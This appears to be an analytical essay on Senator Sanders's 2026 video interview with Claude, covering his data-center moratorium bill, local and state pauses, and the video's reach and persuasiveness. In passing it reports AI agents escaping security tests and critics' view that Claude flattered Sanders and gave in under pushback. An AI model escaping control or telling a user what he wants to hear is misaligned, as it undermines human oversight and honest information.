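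Election results also can't show how many members of Congress kept quiet about AI for fear of attack ads, as Sanders believes most did. Hashim's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) expects members to be less afraid now that the industry's committees have done so badly. Hashim thinks Congress could pass a law early next year requiring testing of the most powerful models, though President Trump would have to sign it. If he is right, Claude was wrong to tell Sanders that "the safeguards won't happen" without a moratorium. But that law would address dangerous models, and Congress could pass it without doing anything about data brokers.

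Leading the Future's money also can't be why the privacy bills of 2022 and 2024 failed, because the network started only in 2025. But the network may make the dispute over preemption harder to settle, since it wants a federal AI law to override the states. Depending on the wording, such a law could also cancel state rules on profiling.

### The same obstacle in Congress

Sanders dismissed Claude's rules as politically unrealistic, but his own proposal had the same problem. The companies have more reason to fight a moratorium, which would stop them from expanding, than a privacy law, which would make some of their business less profitable. Even The New Republic, which admired Sanders's campaign, attributed his bill's poor chances to politicians' fear of the industry's money.

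A supporter of a moratorium quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) saw the spending as a good sign, because it meant the companies were "aware that the momentum is against them". That may be true, but companies also spend heavily when they expect to win.

An unlikely moratorium could still be worth proposing if it would make a privacy law much easier to pass. Let m be the chance that the moratorium passes, a the chance of a privacy law if it does, and b the chance of a privacy law if it doesn't. Then

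increase in the chance of a privacy law = m × (a − b)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a privacy law has a 60% chance of passing if the moratorium passes and a 10% chance if it doesn't. Suppose also that campaigning for the moratorium doesn't distract from the privacy law. If the moratorium has a 2% chance of passing, proposing it makes a privacy law only 1 percentage point more likely. If it has a 40% chance, the increase is 20 points. Sanders's argument therefore works only if the moratorium could pass and would help with privacy.

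### What the bill would do

Six days after the video, Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026). It would immediately stop the construction and upgrading of AI data centers, including half-built ones. It covers any site used to develop or run AI models "at scale". It also covers sites that can draw more than 20 megawatts (roughly the average use of 16,000 American homes) if they have the liquid cooling or densely powered racks that AI hardware usually needs. The bill doesn't define "upgrading", so it is unclear whether a company could replace old chips with faster ones.

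The ban has no end date. Congress would have to pass one or more laws that meet three conditions, and say expressly that the moratorium is over:

- The federal government must review and approve AI products before companies release them.
- Workers must share in the economic gains, and policies must prevent AI from displacing them.
- New data centers must not raise electricity bills, harm the environment or receive subsidies. They must create union jobs, and the communities affected must be able to refuse them.

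The bill uses the word "privacy" once, in its first condition, under which the federal review would have to ensure that AI products don't threaten "privacy and civil rights", the well-being of working families, or the future of humanity. A strict regulator could interpret that phrase broadly and, for example, refuse to approve a chatbot that uses private conversations to choose ads. But the bill doesn't require any of the rules that Claude listed, such as explicit consent, limits on training data, or a right to have data deleted. Because a list of names and addresses isn't an AI product, Congress could also meet all three conditions without restricting data brokers.

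The bill would also require the Secretary of Energy to publish quarterly reports on each AI data center. The reports would cover 11 subjects, including water, noise, wages and cooling chemicals, but not the personal data that companies process there.

One section would ban exports of computer hardware for AI to any country without comparable laws, to address the objection that companies would build abroad. The ban would make it much harder to move new projects overseas, but wouldn't affect foreign data centers that already have their equipment.

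In Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), Ocasio-Cortez began with the immigration agency ICE, which she said was working with AI companies to "surveil Americans". Sanders talked about the economy, democracy and the future of humanity. He did not mention privacy, although he had just published a nine-minute video on the subject.

The Senate sent the bill to its commerce committee on the day Sanders introduced it. Two months later, the legislation tracker Congress.wiki listed no further progress. If the bill doesn't become law before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Their chances should be better in a Congress with large Democratic majorities. Hashim says data center moratoria "may even be on the table", but the current president would still have to sign them.

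### What a pause would leave alone

Passing the bill in March would have stopped very little of what Claude described to Sanders. Data brokers were already sorting Americans into categories in 2014, without the kind of data center the bill covers. Facebook would still choose ads based on people's browsing, and shops could still use existing software to set prices. Chatbot providers could keep using their existing data centers to train models on conversations.

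A better argument for the pause concerns surveillance that isn't yet practical. Having AI watch every camera or listen to every call takes a great deal of computing power, which new data centers will make cheaper. The bill cites Larry Ellison's prediction of constant recording, which a long pause could delay.

A moratorium might not delay surveillance by much. If computing power became scarce, companies would probably keep it for their most profitable uses, which for Meta and Google include advertising based on personal data. Governments could also outbid ordinary customers for it. A surveillance law could restrict the use of computers to track protesters without limiting their use to detect tumors, while a pause on building would apply to both.

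Claude's point that delay lets companies entrench their power can be used to argue both for and against a moratorium. A moratorium would stop the largest companies from expanding, but it would also protect them from new competitors that have no data centers of their own.

### Towns and states that didn't wait

The best reply to the objection about Congress is that a town or a state can stop a data center by itself, because companies need local permits, electricity and water. More than 100 communities had moratoria by the time Sanders announced his bill. In June he told NPR that the idea of a moratorium "did not have much support" at first, but that two state legislatures had since passed one.

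Maine's legislature approved an 18-month pause on data centers above 20 megawatts, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it after lawmakers refused to exempt a project in the town of Jay. New York's legislature passed a 12-month freeze on permits, according to *New York State Gets One Step Closer to a Data Center Moratorium* (Dalban, 2026). On 14 July, Governor Kathy Hochul used an executive order to halt new data centers that need more than 50 megawatts, the first statewide moratorium in the country. *‘I wouldn't call it panic’* (Long and Webb, 2026) reported that AI's advocates feared other Democrats would follow her.

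In November, voters in 10 states decided 41 local measures on data centers, and all but one went against the industry, according to *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026). More than half of the measures were in Ohio, where some towns banned only data centers above 25 megawatts and others banned all of them. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) notes that the incoming governors of Georgia and Maine have called for statewide pauses. Hashim quotes a warning from Goldman Sachs that short-term moratoria could affect about 45% of the planned growth in American data center capacity.

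Sanders was therefore right that a pause was politically possible, and Claude's first answer underestimated the idea. Local opposition began before Sanders took up the issue, but he was calling for a national moratorium when most politicians were still welcoming data centers.

### Leverage over what?

These moratoria have also given governments some leverage. *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics* (Data Center Watch, 2026) reports that New York's order came with plans to make developers pay toward the electricity grid and to reconsider their tax breaks. Maine ended its tax incentives for data centers even though its moratorium failed.

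But this leverage has served the people who live near data centers and share the grid with them. New York's reasons for its pause were the grid, water, air quality and the climate. A town can offer a company a permit in return for cheaper electricity or less noise, but not in return for a national privacy law, and data brokers affect its residents no more than people elsewhere.

Nearly half the states have general privacy laws, and any of them could keep a data center moratorium in place until it passed stronger ones. That would put pressure on Google and Meta, which hold a great deal of personal data and are among the companies most eager to build. It would put little pressure on data brokers and retailers, which can manage without new AI data centers.

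A company can wait out New York's one-year halt or build in another state. The federal bill would give lawmakers far more leverage because it would apply nationwide and last until Congress was satisfied, but it is also the version least likely to pass. If it did pass, lawmakers would still have to choose to use that leverage for privacy, and the bill directs most of it toward jobs, electricity and the environment.

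More time alone would not help much, because members of Congress already know what they disagree about. For example, pausing data center construction would not settle whether a federal privacy law should override California's.

### Sanders's proposals after the video

Privacy became less central to Sanders's later work on AI. In June he proposed a sovereign wealth fund, a publicly owned investment fund, financed by a one-time 50% tax on the stock of the largest AI companies. His office calculated that the fund could pay every American $1,000 a year. He told NPR that the more important benefit was giving the public half the representation at each company and the power to block harmful decisions. When NPR asked why he had written the bill, he listed lost jobs, privacy, children's mental health, democracy and the danger of AI that escapes control. On privacy, he mentioned health and banking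 records.

In principle, the fund could protect privacy better than a moratorium, because the public's representatives could object to how a company uses data it already holds. But they would also have a reason not to object, since the annual checks would depend on the companies' success. Voting to stop Meta from using conversations to choose ads, for example, might reduce the checks.

After AI agents broke out of security tests that summer, Sanders focused on the loss of human control. In his August letter to the heads of three AI companies, Sanders (2026) cited the escaped agents and new viruses that AI had helped create, but did not mention privacy. He demanded a pause in AI development, which is much broader than a halt to construction. By September he was comparing AI with nuclear weapons, in an interview for CBS News' *Bernie Sanders says the potential danger of AI is "probably greater"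 than nuclear weapons* (2026).

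## Did the interview work as political messaging?

A poor argument for a moratorium can still be good politics if it gets people's attention and changes their minds. The video got attention, but it is much harder to tell whether it changed anyone's mind, partly because so many Americans were already worried about AI.

### How many people watched

Sanders posted the video on YouTube and X on 19 March 2026. On 23 March, Techdirt reported more than two million views without naming a platform. The next day Aiello gave a figure of 2.6 million, which seems to be for YouTube alone. The two figures may count different things, so they can't be used to measure how fast the audience was growing.

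The figures below compare the scale of the Sanders video with that of other warnings about AI. The figures for the Sanders video come from Aiello, and the rest come from Fortune (2026) and The Philadelphia Inquirer.

| Warning | Views |
|---|---|
| Jacob Coxon's post about the dangers of AI, September 2026 | More than 100 million within days |
| Jan Leike's post on resigning from OpenAI, May 2024 | 6.1 million |
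| Trailer for the documentary *The AI Doc* | 5.8 million by April 2026 |
| Sanders's interview with Claude | 2.6 million in five days |
| Mrinank Sharma's resignation from Anthropic's safeguards team, February 2026 | About 1 million in two days |

These counts aren't strictly comparable. X, where Leike posted, counts a view whenever a post appears on someone's screen, while YouTube counts one only when someone plays the video. Still, Sanders's audience was large for a nine-minute conversation about privacy, though not extraordinary for a warning about AI. Fortune attributed the reach of Coxon's post to the political mood, since more senior people had made much the same argument several times since 2023.

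Even if every YouTube view had come from a different American adult, only about 1% of American adults would have seen the video. Many viewers probably left early, and anyone who stopped halfway would have missed the part about the moratorium. Sanders's staff can see how long people watched and how many already subscribed to his channel, and those statistics would be more informative than the view count.

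### Jokes that carried the rebuttal

Aiello found much of the criticism on Reddit, in forums for people interested in Claude and Anthropic. One user wrote that "using AI to confirm a decision you already made" was the worst way to use it. Another accused Sanders of "beating an AI into submission". A defender who generally disagreed with Sanders about data centers replied that he had only pushed back and Claude had given in, adding, "That isn't his fault." People who use Claude every day were unlikely to find its answers shocking, so their reaction is weak evidence of how the video affected viewers who had hardly used a chatbot.

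The readers who commented on Vox Populi were closer to the audience Sanders wanted. Several were horrified, but often by things other than privacy. They brought up the environment, the decline of human thinking, Frankenstein's monster and the *Terminator* films. Most of them already liked Sanders. Among these few readers, the video seems to have stirred a general fear of AI more than a worry about data brokers.

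Some of the mockery came from the left. According to The Daily Dot, the technology journalist Taylor Lorenz said the video reminded her of an old joke about "typing 'I'm evil' into a google doc and getting scared". Someone else made a meme from the film *I, Robot* in which Sanders tells Claude to "pretend to be a scary robot". Another user posted a screenshot of the interview with the words "New meme format just dropped".

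Sanders has benefited from memes before. The Forward's *Twitter's meme du jour takes inspiration from a Bernie Sanders campaign video* describes a December 2019 fundraising appeal in which he was "once again asking for your financial support". People borrowed the line for their own requests. They were making fun of his manner, but anyone who saw the joke also learned that he wanted donations. The jokes about Claude were less useful to him because they made fun of the evidence. Someone who saw only the *I, Robot* meme would have learned that chatbots say what people ask them to say, which is Masnick's argument in brief.

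The longest-lasting joke was "Old Man Yells at Claude", after a newspaper headline in *The Simpsons* about an old man yelling at a cloud. RedState used it the day after the video came out. Curtis (2026) used it again more than eight months later, on 3 December, in *Old Man Yells at Claude. And Everything Else*, an article on the conservative site Townhall about Sanders calling AI a national emergency. Both sites belong to the same publisher, so the reuse doesn't show that the joke had spread widely.

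It is also unclear how far such jokes spread beyond people who follow politics closely. Dartmouth (2024) quoted the political scientist Brendan Nyhan calling AI-made political memes "chum for the folks who read a lot of political news online". He was describing AI-made images from the 2024 election, but jokes about a senator and a chatbot probably appeal to much the same people.

Anthropic appears to have made no public comment on the video. Techdirt, Gizmodo, The Daily Dot and Aiello neither quote the company nor mention that it declined to comment. It had little to gain from commenting, since, like Amodei at a hearing, it would have faced an awkward choice between endorsing Claude's answers and disowning them.

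### Earlier uses of AI by politicians

In January 2023 Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California, introduced a resolution urging Congress to pay attention to AI. ChatGPT had written the text after Lieu asked it to write as if it were him. That May, Senator Richard Blumenthal opened a hearing on AI by playing a recording that sounded like him reading a statement. Software had cloned his voice from his speeches in the Senate, and ChatGPT had written the words. Blumenthal then asked what would have happened if the fake had endorsed Ukraine's surrender to Russia. Two weeks later Mette Frederiksen, the Danish prime minister, told parliament that ChatGPT had written part of the speech she had just given.

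All three were demonstrations. Lieu wanted to show that a chatbot could write a passable resolution, and the resolution proved that whether or not its claims were true. Sanders's video, however, works only if viewers believe what Claude says about data collection.

Politicians also use AI simply to make pictures that nobody needs to take as evidence. Mediaite's *Bernie Sanders Left at a Loss for Words* describes a 19-second clip that Donald Trump posted during large protests against him, in which he wears a crown and drops excrement on New York City from a fighter jet.

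The closest precedents for questioning a machine come from the British Parliament. The House of Commons education committee heard from Pepper, a humanoid robot, in 2018. In 2022, a House of Lords committee questioned Ai-Da, a robot that paints. The chair said that Ai-Da was not a witness in its own right and that its creator, Aidan Meller, was responsible for its statements. Sanders did not tell viewers who was responsible for Claude's.

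Journalists had interviewed chatbots before Sanders did. In February 2023, Kevin Roose of The New York Times published a long conversation in which Microsoft's Bing chatbot said it loved him. Sanders may have been the first prominent politician to interview a commercial chatbot as a guest, with apparently unscripted answers, and argue with it. Carvão wrote of the "strange intimacy" of the scene. Sanders had done an odd interview before. Whittier College's *When Bernie Met 'Bernie'* (2019) describes his conversation with the comedian James Adomian, who was impersonating him at the time. Unlike with Claude, everyone knew why Adomian sounded like Sanders.

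Anyone with the app could repeat the interview, which isn't true of most political videos. Masnick, Bailey and one of Schneier's readers ran versions of it, and a Reddit user quoted by Aiello had Claude talk in Sanders's accent. This gave people a reason to keep discussing the video, but it also let skeptics get a different answer within minutes and post it.

In November 2026 a video of Sanders and Claude circulated again. Sinclair (2026) shared it on his climate blog in *Bernie Sanders Quizzes Claude on AI, Privacy, and Security* and quoted Sanders asking whether Claude wanted to add anything about the dangers of AI. The YouTube address differs from the one in March, so the video is a separate upload, but it could be the same conversation. The question would fit near the end of the March interview, just before Claude's closing remarks about privacy and democracy, so a repost seems somewhat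 more likely than a second interview. Only comparing the recordings would settle it.

### Does it help that an AI said it?

People often accept a chatbot's answers without much thought. For *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026), Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave of the University of Pennsylvania ran three experiments in which 1,372 people were given about seven puzzles each. Each puzzle had an answer that seemed obvious but was wrong. In a well-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people want to say that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

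Some participants could consult an AI assistant, and did so in more than half of the trials. Shaw and Nave had secretly set it to answer some puzzles correctly and others incorrectly. In the first experiment, participants with the assistant did 25 percentage points better than people without one when it was right, and 15 points worse when it was wrong. Using the assistant also made people more confident, even when it had misled them. The researchers call this "cognitive surrender". Paying people for correct answers and telling them how they were doing reduced it but didn't get rid of it.

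These results suggest that some of Sanders's viewers would have believed Claude without checking. But the participants were asking for help with a puzzle they had to answer. Viewers of a political video aren't trying to solve anything, and often already know whether they like the politician. Accepting an answer about a ball is also easier than changing one's mind about data centers.

A 2025 experiment by Isabel Gallegos and colleagues at Stanford is closer to the video. They showed 1,601 Americans AI-written arguments about public policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some participants that an expert AI model had written the message, told others that a human policy expert had, and gave the rest no label. The messages moved people's views by almost 10 percentage points on average. Nearly everyone believed the labels, but the labels did not significantly affect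 how much people changed their minds or how accurate they thought the message was.

Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi found in 2024 that people rated news headlines labeled as AI-generated as less accurate, even when the headlines were true or a person had written them. Readers can judge an argument for themselves, but they have to trust someone for the facts in a headline. If the same applies to the video, some viewers may have found the facts about data collection less convincing because they came from an AI, but they would have judged the case for a moratorium on its merits.

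None of these studies tested the idea behind Sanders's caption, that a warning about AI is more shocking when it comes from an AI. Older research on people suggests this could work. In 1966, Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams had students read arguments attributed to a convicted criminal. He was persuasive when he argued for giving prosecutors more power, but not when he argued for giving them less. The political scientist Adam Berinsky later found that a Republican politician was especially convincing when debunking a false rumor about "death panels" in President Obama's health care law, because Republicans had an interest in letting people believe it.

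Claude could have had the same advantage with viewers who saw it as the industry's representative, but much less of one with viewers who knew about sycophancy. The surprise also depends on Claude seeming reluctant, which it didn't. One of Schneier's readers thought the video would have been more credible without Claude's praise for Sanders at the end. Sanders would have lost nothing by cutting that sentence, and Claude would have seemed less biased toward him.

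The format also limited whom the video could persuade. Shaw and Nave found that people who trusted AI more were more likely to follow its wrong answers. Those people may have been the most willing to believe Claude, but they were probably also the least worried about AI. People who already distrusted AI had less reason to believe Claude and needed less persuading. A viewer can consistently trust a chatbot's facts and distrust its maker with personal data, but the video's most memorable line about trust, "You really can't", does little to convey that distinction.

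### Why later polls can't show an effect

Most Americans already shared the video's main worry. In a 2023 Pew Research Center survey, 81% of people who had heard of AI expected companies to use it to handle personal information in ways that would make people uncomfortable. By 2025, half of Americans told Pew they were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, up from 37% in 2021. According to Hayward, only Iran and the Democratic Party were less popular than AI in a March 2026 NBC poll.

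The video's audience was too small to affect a national poll noticeably. Even if each of the 2.6 million views had come from a different American adult and one viewer in ten had begun supporting the moratorium, national support would have risen by about 0.1 percentage points. A poll of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about 3 points. Any larger change in later polls must have had other causes as well. Many other events in 2026 could have affected opinion, including the fights over local data centers and the escape of AI agents from security tests.

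A politician can also succeed by getting people to talk about a subject, even if no one changes their mind. Gizmodo credited Sanders with "keeping the issue front and center", and the video put him at the center of arguments about AI for a week or so. Gizmodo also wrote that he was "clearly gearing up to take on privacy matters next", but he mostly went back to jobs, wealth and the loss of human control. Because a message usually needs repeating to have a lasting effect, the video probably did more to establish Sanders as a leading critic of AI than to make privacy a political issue.

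### An experiment that could measure persuasion

Researchers could still find out whether the video persuades people. They would recruit people who hadn't seen it and assign each of them at random to one of four videos of about the same length:

- The interview as Sanders published it.
- The same interview with a privacy researcher speaking Claude's lines.
- Sanders making the same points alone.
- A video about something else.

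Comparing the first group with the last would show the total effect, and comparing the first with the second would show whether an AI makes a better witness than a person. Participants would rate their support for a moratorium and for a privacy law from 0 to 100 and answer factual questions about data brokers. They would repeat both a month later, since the effects of political messages often fade. A fifth group could watch the interview and then see the *I, Robot* meme, to test whether the mockery undid the effect.

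If ratings have a standard deviation of 30 points, a study would need about 1,570 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point difference. Asking for the same rating before the video would reduce that to about 565 per group if the before and after ratings had a correlation of 0.8.

This experiment would miss the main advantage of the format, because it makes everyone watch. To measure that, researchers could show another group a page of video thumbnails and record which ones they choose. The overall effect of a video is then

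average shift in the whole audience = share who watch × average shift among those who watch

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 6% of people click on a video of Sanders talking to Claude, 2% click on one of him talking alone, and either video shifts its viewers' opinions by 3 points. Averaged over everyone, including those who didn't click, the interview shifts opinion by 0.18 points and the solo video by 0.06. The interview has three times the effect because three times as many people watch it, even though it is no more persuasive. But if the people who choose to watch are mostly Sanders's supporters, there may be little room to shift their opinions.
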